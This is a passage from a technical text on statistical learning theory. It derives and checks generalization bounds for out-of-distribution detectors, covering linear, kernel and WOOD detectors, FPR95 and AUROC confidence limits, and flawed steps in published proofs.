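Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the first general bound of this type in 1971. In the form that Devroye reports, the probability that the largest gap in either direction reaches $t$ is at most $4\,s(2n)\,e^{-nt^2/8}$, where $s(2n)$ is the largest number of different patterns of decisions the class can produce on $2n$ points. These are the $n$ real points and the $n$ points of a ghost sample, which their proof also uses. Threshold rules produce $2n+1$ patterns, so with $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ the bound on the gap is 0.107. The theorem with Rademacher complexity gives 0.028 for the gap in one direction. An inequality that Massart proved in 1990 specifically for threshold rules gives 0.014 for both directions.

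McDiarmid's inequality is from 1989. Raginsky and Sason (2015) trace the martingale approach behind it to Hoeffding in 1963 and Azuma in 1967. In 1991, Devroye applied the inequality to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's supremum, observing that changing one data point changes the supremum by at most $1/n$. This is the first half of the proof above. Koltchinskii and others introduced Rademacher complexity around 2001 to bound the mean using the actual data instead of the worst case. Bartlett and Mendelson credit the contraction lemma to Ledoux and Talagrand in their 2002 paper, which became a standard reference on Rademacher complexity.

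Formulas from that paper use a different scaling. Bartlett and Mendelson define the complexity with a factor $2/n$ instead of $1/n$ and with an absolute value around the sum, so their complexity is at least twice the one used here. Their bound for classifiers with outputs $\pm1$ therefore contains half the complexity of the classifiers. With the absolute value, the contraction lemma has an extra factor of 2 and requires $\phi(0)=0$. Without this requirement, the lemma would fail for a constant loss of 1, which is Lipschitz with $L=0$ but has positive complexity because a sum of random signs is rarely exactly zero. To meet the requirement, their general theorem subtracts from each loss its value at output zero. This doubles the range, and McDiarmid's inequality must then be applied to the subtracted part as well. The resulting square root, $\sqrt{8\log(2/\delta)/n}$, is more than four times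 as large as the one in the theorem above.

### A machine-checked proof

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves the bound in Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. The code covers the definitions, symmetrisation, McDiarmid's inequality and the final theorem. This version bounds the gap in both directions and defines the complexity with an absolute value. It also assumes $|f|\le b$, which gives the term $b\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$. Subtracting ½ from a loss between 0 and 1 gives $b=\tfrac12$, and the term becomes the usual $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. Karayel and Tan had already written a machine-checked proof of McDiarmid's inequality in 2023, using another proof assistant, Isabelle.

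The Lean proof makes explicit that the supremum over the class must be measurable, which textbooks usually leave unstated. If the class has uncountably many functions, the supremum may not be measurable, and then the probability that it exceeds some value is undefined. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the theorem for countable classes. They then extend it to classes whose functions depend continuously on parameters from a separable space, meaning that some countable set of parameters comes arbitrarily close to every other. The supremum over that countable set equals the supremum over the whole class. This extension covers neural networks with real-valued weights and a continuous, bounded loss. It does not cover the 0/1 loss of a threshold rule, which jumps as the threshold passes a data point, but the countable version is enough there because rational thresholds alone give the same supremum.

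The work took more than two years. Sonoda and colleagues designed the strategy and wrote most of the proofs by hand, and from mid-2025 they used AI models for routine steps such as converting between types of numbers. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes a larger Lean library of about 30,000 lines, for which people planned the proofs and an AI agent wrote them over about 500 hours of supervised work. Zhang and colleagues criticise the earlier formalisation for controlling the gap over the entire function class. This gives loose rates because the class may contain many poor detectors that training would never return, and the bound has to cover their gaps too. They formalise localised bounds, which consider only functions close to the best one in the class, and apply them to least-squares regression.

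## A worked bound for linear and kernel detectors

Suppose a fixed map $\phi$ turns each image $x$ into a vector of features, for instance the activations in a late layer of a network trained on other data. A linear detector gives the image the score $s(x)=\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$, the inner product of the features with a weight vector $w$, and rejects the image if the score is above zero. The weight vector can be any $w$ of length at most $B$, and the feature vectors have length at most $R$, if necessary after rescaling. For this class of detectors, we can calculate every term of the general bound by hand.

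### The complexity of a linear score

On a sample of $n$ points,

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|\le B}\Big\langle w,\sum_i\sigma_i\phi(x_i)\Big\rangle=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i\phi(x_i)\Big\|\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_i\|\phi(x_i)\|^2}\le\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The second equality holds because the best $w$ points in the same direction as the signed sum and has the maximum length $B$. The next step uses the fact that the mean of a length is at most the square root of the mean squared length. Expanding the squared length gives terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\langle\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\rangle$, which average to zero unless $i=j$. The sum is a random walk of $n$ steps, each of length at most $R$ and taken forwards or backwards at random, so its average distance from the start is at most $R\sqrt n$.

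The bound does not depend on the number of features, so a score on 2,000 features has the same limit as a score on two. The notes *Rademacher complexity* also show that $R$ need not be a hard limit. Once we average over samples, we can replace it with the root mean square length of the feature vector, which is finite even when the features are normally distributed and the vector can be arbitrarily long. The calculation loses little because, by the Khintchine–Kahane inequality, the average length of the signed sum is at least 71% of its root mean square length.

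### The bound in numbers

With the threshold at zero, the margin $u$ is $s(x)$ on an OOD input and $-s(x)$ on an ID input. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{u})$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the margin grows. It is steepest at $u=0$, where its slope is $-1/4$, so it is $\tfrac14$-Lipschitz, and by the contraction lemma the losses have complexity at most $BR/(4\sqrt n)$. With a failure probability of $\delta/2$ for each of the two samples, the general bound limits the gap on a sample of size $n$ to

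$$\frac{BR}{2\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Take $B=5$, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, with 50,000 ID images and 500 outliers.

| | 50,000 ID images | 500 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity term | 0.011 | 0.112 |
| McDiarmid term | 0.006 | 0.061 |
| Limit on the gap | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Both terms shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so complexity makes up 65% of the gap at any sample size. The outlier sample has a hundred times fewer points than the ID sample, so its gap is ten times as large and accounts for most of the total gap. Another 50,000 ID images would lower the sum of the two gaps by 0.005, while another 500 outliers would lower it by 0.05. Reducing the OOD gap to 0.05 would require about 6,000 outliers.

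These limits apply to the sigmoid loss. Every wrong decision has a loss of at least ½, so the error rate is at most twice the expected loss. With $B=5$ and $R=1$, no score exceeds 5, so the loss is never below 0.007. Even if the detector gave all 500 training outliers the highest possible score, we could conclude only that it misses at most $2\times(0.007+0.173)$, or 36%, of future outliers. The same calculation for the ID sample gives a false-rejection rate of at most 5%.

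The threshold was fixed at zero here. If training can also move it between −5 and 5, the complexity term can double, which raises the OOD gap to 0.28. The complexity term is also proportional to the weight bound $B$, so with 500 outliers the generalisation bound becomes vacuous once $B$ reaches about 42.

Bandeira and colleagues use the ramp loss instead, which gives a complexity term of $2BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ for a margin of $\gamma$ and bounds the error rate without the extra doubling. Only the ratio $B/\gamma$ matters, because multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies every margin by ten. With $\gamma=2.5$, the OOD gap is 0.24. If every training outlier scored at least 2.5, the bound on the share of missed outliers would also be 0.24.

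### Testing a finished detector instead

Testing a finished detector on fresh data removes the complexity term and leaves only the McDiarmid term, which is then the same as Hoeffding's. With 500 fresh outliers, this term is 0.061, regardless of the norm of the weight vector or the number of features. The bound also applies directly to the error rate, so it needs neither the sigmoid nor the doubling.

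Fresh outliers may be scarce, but testing needs only a small number of them. If a developer holds back 62 of the 500 outliers for testing, the allowance is 0.172, as small as the training bound for all 500. Holding back 250 reduces it to 0.086. The training bound is therefore a poor way to certify this detector once it is trained.

Hoeffding's inequality itself gives a loose bound when errors are rare. If the detector catches all 500 held-out outliers, Hoeffding gives an upper bound of 6.1% on its miss rate, while an exact binomial calculation gives 0.7% at the same confidence.

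### FPR95 and its estimated threshold

Benchmarks rarely report the error at a threshold fixed in advance. For FPR95, the ID sample determines the threshold, and the OOD sample gives the share of outliers accepted at that threshold. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) reviewed ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling effort could not assign to any of the thousand classes. They found 655 that clearly show something outside those classes and used them as outliers, with 48,365 other validation images as ID data.

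The threshold depends only on the ID images. Given those images, it is fixed, and the share of outliers accepted is an ordinary average over 655 images. Rozumnyi and colleagues put the half-width of its 95% confidence interval at under 3.9 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not rely on a normal approximation, gives a half-width of 5.3 points.

Choosing the best of many detectors on the same outliers reintroduces part of the complexity term. The benchmark combines eight supervised classifiers with 21 scores each, and the lowest FPR95 among these 168 combinations is 64.4%. The one-sided allowance at $\delta=0.05$ would be 4.8 points for a single combination chosen beforehand. For the best of the 168, it is 7.9 points, so that combination's actual false-positive rate at the same threshold may be as high as 72.3%.

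Estimating the threshold adds a separate error. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, use the known result that if a threshold is set from $n$ ID scores to reject a share $\tau$ of ID inputs, the true share it rejects follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\tau$ rounded down. They checked this on 530,000 extra house-number images from SVHN. They set a threshold for 10% false alarms on each of 53 separate batches of 10,000 images and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted distribution. For FPR95 the target is 5%, and with 10,000 ID scores the true share lies between about 4.6% and 5.4% in 95% of samples.

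A small error in the share of ID inputs rejected shifts FPR95 by that error times the ratio of the OOD to the ID score density at the threshold. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores (mean 0 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs), this ratio is 1.9, so an error of 0.4 points in the ID share shifts FPR95 by about 0.8 points.

The ratio has no upper bound in general. If all outliers scored almost exactly at the threshold, a tiny shift could take FPR95 from 0 to 100%. No useful bound on the false positive rate at the exact 95% point can therefore hold for every distribution. A guarantee can instead bound both error rates at the threshold actually in use, which are also the rates that matter in deployment.

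In deployment, the threshold may change as people identify more outliers. *ASAT* (2025) describes a system that learns from this feedback and keeps the share of accepted outliers below a chosen limit. It uses a confidence bound that holds at all times simultaneously, because a bound for a single time would not cover repeated updates to the threshold.

### The area under the ROC curve

The other common measure, the AUROC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs rejected against the share of ID inputs rejected as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Its estimate from $n$ ID and $m$ OOD points is the share of the $nm$ ID–OOD pairs that the detector ranks correctly.

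An error rate does not determine the AUROC, so the AUROC needs its own bound. *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2005) gives an example that can be translated to OOD detection. Suppose four ID inputs score −2, −1, 3 and 4, four outliers score 1, 2, 5 and 6, and inputs scoring above zero are flagged as outliers. Two of the eight decisions are wrong, and the AUROC is 12/16. Swapping the ID scores 3 and 4 with the outlier scores 5 and 6 still gives two errors but lowers the AUROC to 8/16, which is no better than chance.

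With 10,000 ID points and 500 outliers there are five million pairs. Treating them as independent in Hoeffding's inequality would give an allowance of 0.0005, which is far too small, because each outlier appears in 10,000 pairs. McDiarmid's inequality avoids the problem, since only the points have to be independent. Replacing one ID point affects the $m$ pairs it belongs to, so it moves the average by at most $m/(nm)=1/n$. Replacing one outlier moves it by at most $1/m$. For one fixed detector, the true AUROC is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than the estimate minus

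$$\sqrt{\Big(\frac1n+\frac1m\Big)\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2}} .$$

At $\delta=0.05$ this is 0.056. Even an unlimited supply of ID data would only reduce it to 0.055.

Agarwal and colleagues derive a two-sided interval, which here has a half-width of 0.062. They compare their bound with two alternatives based on the largest possible variance of the AUROC. For these sample sizes, Chebyshev's inequality would give 0.100 and a normal approximation 0.044. The normal approximation is tighter but reliable only for large samples.

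They also prove a bound for scores learned from the same data. They adapt an older kind of proof that counts patterns of decisions, so the bound depends on the number of different pairwise rankings the class can produce instead of on Rademacher complexity. The last step uses McDiarmid's inequality, whereas Hoeffding's is enough for error rates. The constants are so large that, even for a class that could produce only one ranking, the bound is 0.27 with 10,000 ID points and 500 outliers. The AUROC of a sensible detector lies between 0.5 and 1, so this leaves little room for an informative result.

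Novello and colleagues correct the AUROC differently. At every threshold, they replace the measured share of ID inputs rejected with an upper limit, chosen so that all the limits hold at once with 99% probability. On the OpenOOD benchmark, this typically lowers the AUROC by one to two percentage points. For example, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and similar-looking outliers, the AUROC of the largest-class-probability score falls from 87.7% to 86.6%. They note that the differences between published methods are often smaller than that. However, their correction covers only the randomness of the ID sample. McDiarmid's inequality gives a similar correction of 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 ID inputs alone, and when there are few outliers, most of the uncertainty comes from them.

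### A kernel detector for time series

The linear calculation uses the features only through their inner products. A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that computes the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ directly, even if there are infinitely many features. The squared length of $\phi(x_i)$ is then $k(x_i,x_i)$. These squared lengths sum to the trace of the kernel matrix $K$, which holds the kernel values for all pairs of training points, so the complexity is at most $\frac Bn\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}K}$.

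Arashloo (2026), in *Signature-Kernel One-Class Learning with Manifold Regularisation for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, applies this to readings from machines such as spacecraft and water-treatment plants. The method cuts each series into windows of 100 time steps. Its signature kernel compares two windows as paths, so that the order of events counts but the speed at which they unfold does not. Training places a sphere with centre $C$ around the normal windows in feature space, and the detector rejects windows that fall outside. The kernel is normalised so that every feature vector has length 1, hence

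$$\|\phi(x)-C\|^2=1+\|C\|^2-\langle 2C,\phi(x)\rangle .$$

The distance from the centre is thus a linear score, apart from a constant. The function class is the set of all $x\mapsto\langle\eta,\phi(x)\rangle$ with $\|\eta\|\le\Lambda$. The trace of $K$ is $n$, so the complexity is at most $\Lambda/\sqrt n$, the same bound as for linear scores with $B=\Lambda$ and $R=1$.

Arashloo then bounds the probability of a wrong decision by

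$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\frac{\zeta_i}{\tau^2}\Big)^p+\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal G)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the amount by which window $i$ falls short of the margin $\tau^2$, $p$ is an exponent chosen by the user, and $\mathcal G$ is the class of scores. The middle term is too small. The general theorem requires twice the complexity of the losses, and this loss has a slope of up to $p/\tau^2$, so the term should be $2p/\tau^2$ times as large. The author's earlier *ℓp Slack Norm Support Vector Data Description* (2022) does use the class of margin losses at this point and includes a contraction step. The factor of 2 may have disappeared through a change of definition, since some authors build it into the complexity, as Bartlett and Mendelson do.

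The paper never computes a value for the bound, but we can estimate one. The centre $C$ is a weighted combination of training windows, and the absolute values of the weights add up to a parameter $\nu$, which is chosen from 1.1, 2, 4 and 10 in the experiments. So $\Lambda=2\nu$ is large enough. With $\nu=2$, $p=2$, $\tau^2=0.5$, 10,000 windows and $\delta=0.05$, for example, the last two terms of the printed formula add up to 0.08. Including the missing factor raises their sum to 0.36. That figure doesn't yet account for the radius and the margin, which are also chosen during training.

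A more serious problem is that the windows are not independent. Each starts one time step after the last, so neighbours share 99 of their 100 steps. Keeping only every hundredth window would remove the overlap but make both terms ten times larger, raising even the printed 0.08 to 0.8. The remaining windows could still depend on each other, for instance if a sensor drifts slowly.

Arashloo uses the bound mainly to compare two versions of the method. The new version adds a penalty when similar windows get different scores. This is equivalent to replacing $K$ with a matrix of smaller trace, so the complexity limit is smaller for the same $\Lambda$. However, the penalty relies on a graph of similarities between the training windows, so the function class depends on the sample, which the proof does not allow. Using the larger class without the penalty, which contains every function the new version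 can return, repairs this but removes the theoretical advantage. (The kernel's width, which also comes from the training windows, would have to be fixed separately.) The evidence for the penalty is experimental, with improved detection on all five benchmarks.

### Training on normal data alone

The bound for the time-series detector covers anomalies only to the extent that the training sample contains them. Arashloo had no real anomalies for training and used artificial ones, acknowledging that the procedure for generating them may not produce every type. Any guarantee about missed anomalies therefore applies only to artificial anomalies generated by the same procedure.

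A method trained purely on normal data has no OOD sample, so the general bound limits $R_{\text{in}}$, the share of normal inputs rejected, but not $R_{\text{out}}$. A detector that rejects 5% of all inputs at random has the same false-rejection rate as one that rejects 5% of normal inputs and every outlier, but the first misses 95% of outliers. Comparing error rates on normal data cannot distinguish the two, however large the sample. One-class methods try to do better by drawing a tight boundary around the normal inputs. This works if outliers mostly fall outside the boundary, but a sample of normal inputs cannot show whether they do.

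## A detector trained with labelled outliers: the WOOD bound

A bound on missed outliers requires a sample of outliers, and the most direct way to get that sample is to collect examples and label them OOD. *WOOD* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) trains an image classifier on such a sample with a loss based on the Wasserstein distance. It also proves a generalisation bound for the classifier, using McDiarmid's inequality, a ghost sample and Rademacher complexity. The proof has several gaps, but most have simple repairs, some of which make the bound much smaller.

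### The score and the loss

The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the lowest cost of turning one into the other by moving probability around. For distributions $r$ and $q$ over $K$ classes, let $M_{jk}$ be the cost of moving one unit of probability from class $j$ to class $k$, and let $P_{jk}$ be the amount moved. Then

$$W(r,q)=\min_P\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}M_{jk},$$

where the minimum is over all plans $P$ that start from $r$ and end at $q$.

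WOOD scores an input $x$ by the distance from the classifier's output probabilities $f(x)$ to the nearest one-hot distribution, $s(x)=\min_k W(f(x),y^k)$, where $y^k$ puts all the probability on class $k$. The score is near zero when the classifier is confident and high when the probabilities are spread out.

Since all the probability has to end up in class $k$, only one plan is possible, and the distance has a simple formula. Wang and colleagues tried two cost matrices. With the "binary" matrix, every move to another class costs 1, so $W(f(x),y^k)=1-f_k(x)$ and

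$$s(x)=1-\max_k f_k(x).$$

This is the old score based on the largest class probability, apart from the constant 1. The "dynamic" matrix depends on the output itself and gives $s(x)=1-\sum_k f_k(x)^2$. For the output $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, the two scores are 0.3 and 0.46. Both are largest for a uniform output, where they equal $1-1/K$, or 0.9 for ten classes. Wang and colleagues recommend the dynamic matrix when there are many classes, because their iterative solver took 0.0035 seconds per score with it and 0.0307 with the binary one. The formulas give both scores directly, without the solver.

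So with the binary matrix the novelty lies in the training. For $N_{\text{in}}$ labelled ID images and $N_{\text{out}}$ outliers, the loss is

$$\frac1{N_{\text{in}}}\sum_{i}-\ln f_{y_i}(x_i)\;-\;\beta\,\frac1{N_{\text{out}}}\sum_{j}s(x'_j).$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy. The second rewards high scores on outliers, with a weight $\beta$ that Wang and colleagues set to 0.1 after a grid search. Outlier exposure, like WOOD, pushes the output on outliers towards the uniform distribution, but it uses a cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. WOOD's outlier term always lies between 0 and 1, which makes the outlier half of the proof much easier.

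### Results in 2021

Wang and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, and compared WOOD with two detectors that leave the classifier's training unchanged. ODIN rescales the class probabilities and slightly alters the input, while the Mahalanobis detector measures distances between features inside the network. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the outliers, FPR95 was 15.9% for ODIN, 18.7% for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.05% for WOOD with the binary matrix. With cropped images from TinyImageNet as the outliers, the figures were 13.4%, 48.8% and "< 0.000001", in the same order.

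That last figure is more precise than the data can support. The test set held 10,000 outliers, so a single miss would give a rate of 0.0001. Even with no misses, an exact binomial calculation shows only that the rate is below 0.0003, with 95% confidence.

The comparison also favours WOOD, because WOOD retrained the whole network on outliers. Wang and colleagues' released code takes the name of a single OOD dataset, which suggests that the training and test outliers came from the same collection. This matches the theorem's setting, but it makes detection easier than it would be in deployment.

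Newer detectors use transport costs in other ways. *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures the cost of moving test inputs to typical ID examples. *Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function* (2025) reports improving mean FPR95 by 7.19% over GEN, an earlier score, on a CIFAR-10 benchmark.

### The theorem

Let $\hat f$ be the network that minimises the WOOD loss on the training sample, and let $\mathcal L(f)$ be the expected loss of a network $f$. Theorem 3.2 of the paper states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

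$$\mathcal L(\hat f)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathcal L(f)\;\le\;\frac{4\sqrt2}{m}\,\mathfrak R_{N_{\text{in}}}(\mathcal F)+2\sqrt{\frac{(1-m)^2\log(1/\delta)}{2N_{\text{in}}m^2}}+\beta\left(16\,\alpha_M\,\mathfrak R_{N_{\text{out}}}(\mathcal F)+2\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_M^2\log(1/\delta)}{2N_{\text{out}}}}\right).$$

Here $\alpha_M$ is the largest entry of the cost matrix (1 for the binary matrix), and $m$ is the smallest probability that the trained network gives to any class on any ID training image.

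The left-hand side is the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained network is than the best network in the class. Unlike the generalisation gap, it compares two networks. If the best network in the class is a poor detector, the trained network can have a small excess risk and still be a poor detector.

### From two suprema to four terms

The proof in Appendix E follows Frogner, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss*, who used the distance to train classifiers whose mistakes have different costs. Write $\hat{\mathcal L}$ for the loss on the sample and $f^*$ for the best network in the class. Then

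$$\mathcal L(\hat f)-\mathcal L(f^*)=\big[\mathcal L(\hat f)-\hat{\mathcal L}(\hat f)\big]+\big[\hat{\mathcal L}(\hat f)-\hat{\mathcal L}(f^*)\big]+\big[\hat{\mathcal L}(f^*)-\mathcal L(f^*)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat f$ has the lowest training loss. (If training stops short of the minimum, the shortfall has to be added to the bound.) Each of the other brackets is at most the largest gap in the class, in absolute value. With $R_1$ for the expected cross-entropy on ID images and $R_2$ for the expected score on outliers, this gives

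$$\mathcal L(\hat f)-\mathcal L(f^*)\le 2\sup_f|R_1(f)-\hat R_1(f)|+2\beta\sup_f|R_2(f)-\hat R_2(f)| .$$

Wang and colleagues then apply McDiarmid's inequality to each supremum. A score lies between 0 and $\alpha_M$, so replacing one outlier changes the second supremum by at most $\alpha_M/N_{\text{out}}$. They bound the cross-entropy using $-\ln p\le 1/p-1$. If no probability is below $m$, the loss therefore lies between 0 and $1/m-1$, and replacing one ID image changes the first supremum by at most $(1-m)/(mN_{\text{in}})$. McDiarmid's inequality turns these two bounds into the square-root terms in the theorem.

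Symmetrisation, using ghost samples and random signs, bounds the mean of each supremum by twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. The contraction lemma then bounds that complexity by the complexity of the networks times a Lipschitz constant, which is $\sqrt2/m$ for the cross-entropy and $4\alpha_M$ for the score. Multiplying each constant by 2 for symmetrisation and by 2 again for the two brackets gives the coefficients $4\sqrt2/m$ and $16\alpha_M$.

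### The price of a small probability

With 50,000 ID images, $\delta=0.05$ and $m=0.01$, the square-root term for the cross-entropy is 1.08. For comparison, a network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 2.30.

Most of the 1.08 comes from the inequality $-\ln p\le1/p-1$, which is very loose for small $p$. At $p=0.01$ the loss is 4.6, but the inequality bounds it only by 99. The range of $-\ln p$ for $p\ge m$ is at most $\ln(1/m)$, and using this bound instead reduces the term to 0.05.

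A floor of 0.01 is also unrealistic. With ten classes, it limits the highest predicted probability on any training image to 0.91, because the other nine classes each have at least 0.01. The WOOD loss rewards confident predictions on ID images, so successful training makes $m$ tiny.

| Smallest probability $m$ | Highest possible confidence, ten classes | Square-root term as printed | With the range $\ln(1/m)$ |
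|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 0.991 | 10.9 | 0.076 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99991 | 1,095 | 0.126 |

The printed term grows like $1/m$, so it becomes vacuous as soon as the classifier performs well, whereas the corrected term grows only logarithmically.

### A floor that depends on the trained network

In both versions of the term, $m$ comes from the trained network and its training images, but McDiarmid's inequality needs a single constant that holds for every network in the class and every possible input. Frogner and colleagues state the condition for all points in the input space. In WOOD's version, the points come from a set $\mathcal D$, which is also the paper's symbol for the sample.

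Frogner and colleagues did not face this difficulty, because a Wasserstein loss never exceeds the largest entry of the cost matrix. WOOD combines the Wasserstein loss with cross-entropy, which is unbounded. For example, doubling the last layer's weights roughly doubles the cross-entropy on each example that the network confidently misclassifies.

This gap makes the theorem false as printed. Suppose that one ID image in a million is of a rare kind and that the class contains only two networks, which treat outliers identically. Network A gives the right class a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01 on ordinary images, but its loss on the rare images is two million. Network B gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on every image. About 95% of samples of 50,000 images contain no rare image, and on these samples training selects A, with $m=0.01$. The theorem then bounds the excess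 risk by about 1.1, because a class of two almost identical networks has almost no complexity. But the rare images add 2 to A's expected loss, so its excess risk is about 2. The bound therefore fails in about 95% of samples, although the theorem guarantees it in at least 95%. No real network has a loss of two million on an image, but the theorem's assumptions allow it.

Combes's extension of McDiarmid's inequality does not fill the gap, because it only shows concentration around the function's mean conditional on a set of high probability. If that set has probability $1-p$ and the function never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, the conditional mean differs from the ordinary mean by at most $2pF$, but the cross-entropy has no such bound. The differences on the set would also have to be bounded for the whole class, whereas $m$ describes only the trained network.

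The solution is to fix the range of the loss before seeing the data. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) replaces every probability below a chosen floor $p_{\min}$ with $p_{\min}$, so that the loss lies between 0 and $\ln(1/p_{\min})$. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) does this with $p_{\min} = 10^{-4}$, which gives a range of 9.2 and a square-root term of 0.10 for 50,000 images. The guarantee applies only to the modified loss, which is the same for a probability of one in a billion as for one in ten thousand.

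One can also mix the network's output with the uniform distribution, using $(1-\alpha)f_k+\alpha/K$ in place of $f_k$, so that no loss can exceed $\ln(K/\alpha)$. Two recent papers on language models use this method, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) and *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026). The mixed probabilities still add up to one, so the guarantee covers a classifier that one could deploy. Mixing raises the loss on any image by at most $-\ln(1-\alpha)$. If a bound contains the range multiplied by $C$, the sum of that term and the maximum added loss is smallest at $\alpha=C/(1+C)$, which is close to the choice in the 2025 paper. Here $C$ is 0.011, so $\alpha$ is also about 0.011. The range is 6.8, the square-root term is 0.075, and mixing adds at most 0.011 to the loss on any image.

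### Measuring the slope in the raw outputs

The factor $1/m$ also appears in the contraction step, because the slope of $-\ln p$ is $-1/p$. This factor disappears if we measure the slope with respect to the network's raw outputs, the logits $u_1,\dots,u_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $f_k=e^{u_k}/\sum_j e^{u_j}$, so the loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$-\ln f_y=-u_y+\ln\sum_j e^{u_j}.$$

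The cross-entropy loss $-\log f_y$ has derivative $f_y-1$ with respect to $u_y$ and $f_j$ with respect to any other logit $u_j$. The squared length of this gradient is $(1-f_y)^2+\sum_{j\ne y}f_j^2$. The probabilities in the sum add up to $1-f_y$, so the squared length is at most $2(1-f_y)^2$ and the length is at most $\sqrt2$. *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning* (2023) uses the same constant.

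The steepness of the logarithm at small probabilities therefore doesn't make the Lipschitz constant large, because softmax is equally flat there. When $f_y$ is tiny, a change in $u_y$ hardly changes $f_y$. Bounding the logarithm and softmax separately loses this cancellation. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proved that $\tfrac12$ is the best possible Lipschitz constant for softmax, where many earlier papers had used 1. Multiplying $\tfrac12$ by the logarithm's slope of 100 at $m=0.01$ still gives a constant of 50 instead of 1.41.

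The repair alone does not bound the range of the loss, since the logits can be arbitrarily large. Fixing a bound on the weights in advance does bound it, because the loss is at most $\ln K$ plus the gap between the largest logit and the correct class's logit. Fixed floors and mixing keep the constant of $\sqrt2$, because neither makes the loss steeper anywhere.

Nair's result also improves the constant for the outlier score. The largest probability changes by at most as much as the output vector does, so with the binary matrix the score is $\tfrac12$-Lipschitz in the logits. Wang and colleagues use the constant $4\alpha_M$, which is eight times as large. Frogner and colleagues derived it for logits, but WOOD's proof applies it to probabilities. The derivation also relies on the triangle inequality, which need not hold for the dynamic matrix. For that matrix, the difference between $\sum_k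 p_k^2$ and $\sum_k q_k^2$ is at most $\|p+q\|\,\|p-q\|$, and the first factor is at most 2, so by Nair's result the score is 1-Lipschitz in the logits.

### Ten outputs instead of one

The contraction lemma in WOOD's proof applies to functions with a single real output, but the classifier has $K$ outputs. The complexity $\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)$ in the theorem is also undefined, because the paper defines Rademacher complexity for real-valued functions and $\mathcal F$ contains vector-valued ones.

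The usual proof of the lemma breaks down where it drops the absolute value from $|f(x_1)-f'(x_1)|$. For vectors, the corresponding expression is the length $\|f(x_1)-f'(x_1)\|$, and trading the places of $f$ and $f'$ does not turn it into a plain difference. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, gets round this with a separate random sign for every output. The length of a vector $v$ is at most $\sqrt2$ times the average of $|\sum_k\sigma_kv_k|$ over random signs, and this is again the absolute value of a single number. If each loss $h_i$ is $L$-Lipschitz, the result is

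$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\sum_i\sigma_i h_i(f(x_i))\;\le\;\sqrt2\,L\;\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\sum_{i,k}\sigma_{ik}f_k(x_i).$$

Maurer shows that no universal constant makes the inequality true if it has only one sign per image and uses the length of $\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i)$ on the right-hand side.

Since $h_i$ may differ from image to image, the label can be part of the loss function. WOOD's proof instead treats the label as a second input, which adds an unnecessary factor of $\sqrt2$. Its lemma also requires the loss to be zero when the output is zero, but the cross-entropy is infinite there. This condition is unnecessary because WOOD defines complexity without an absolute value.

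The right-hand side of Maurer's inequality is at most the sum of the complexities of the individual outputs. For ten similar outputs, the repair therefore introduces a factor of about 14. Frogner and colleagues included such a factor, and their bound contains $32K$ where WOOD's has 16. The sum is exact when each output has its own separate parameters, but it can be far too large when the outputs share a limit on their parameters. For a linear last layer with weight matrix $W$, where the squares of all the weights add up to at most $B^2$ and the feature vectors have length at most 1, Maurer's calculation gives $B\sqrt{K/n}$ after division by $n$, which grows with $\sqrt K$ instead of $K$.

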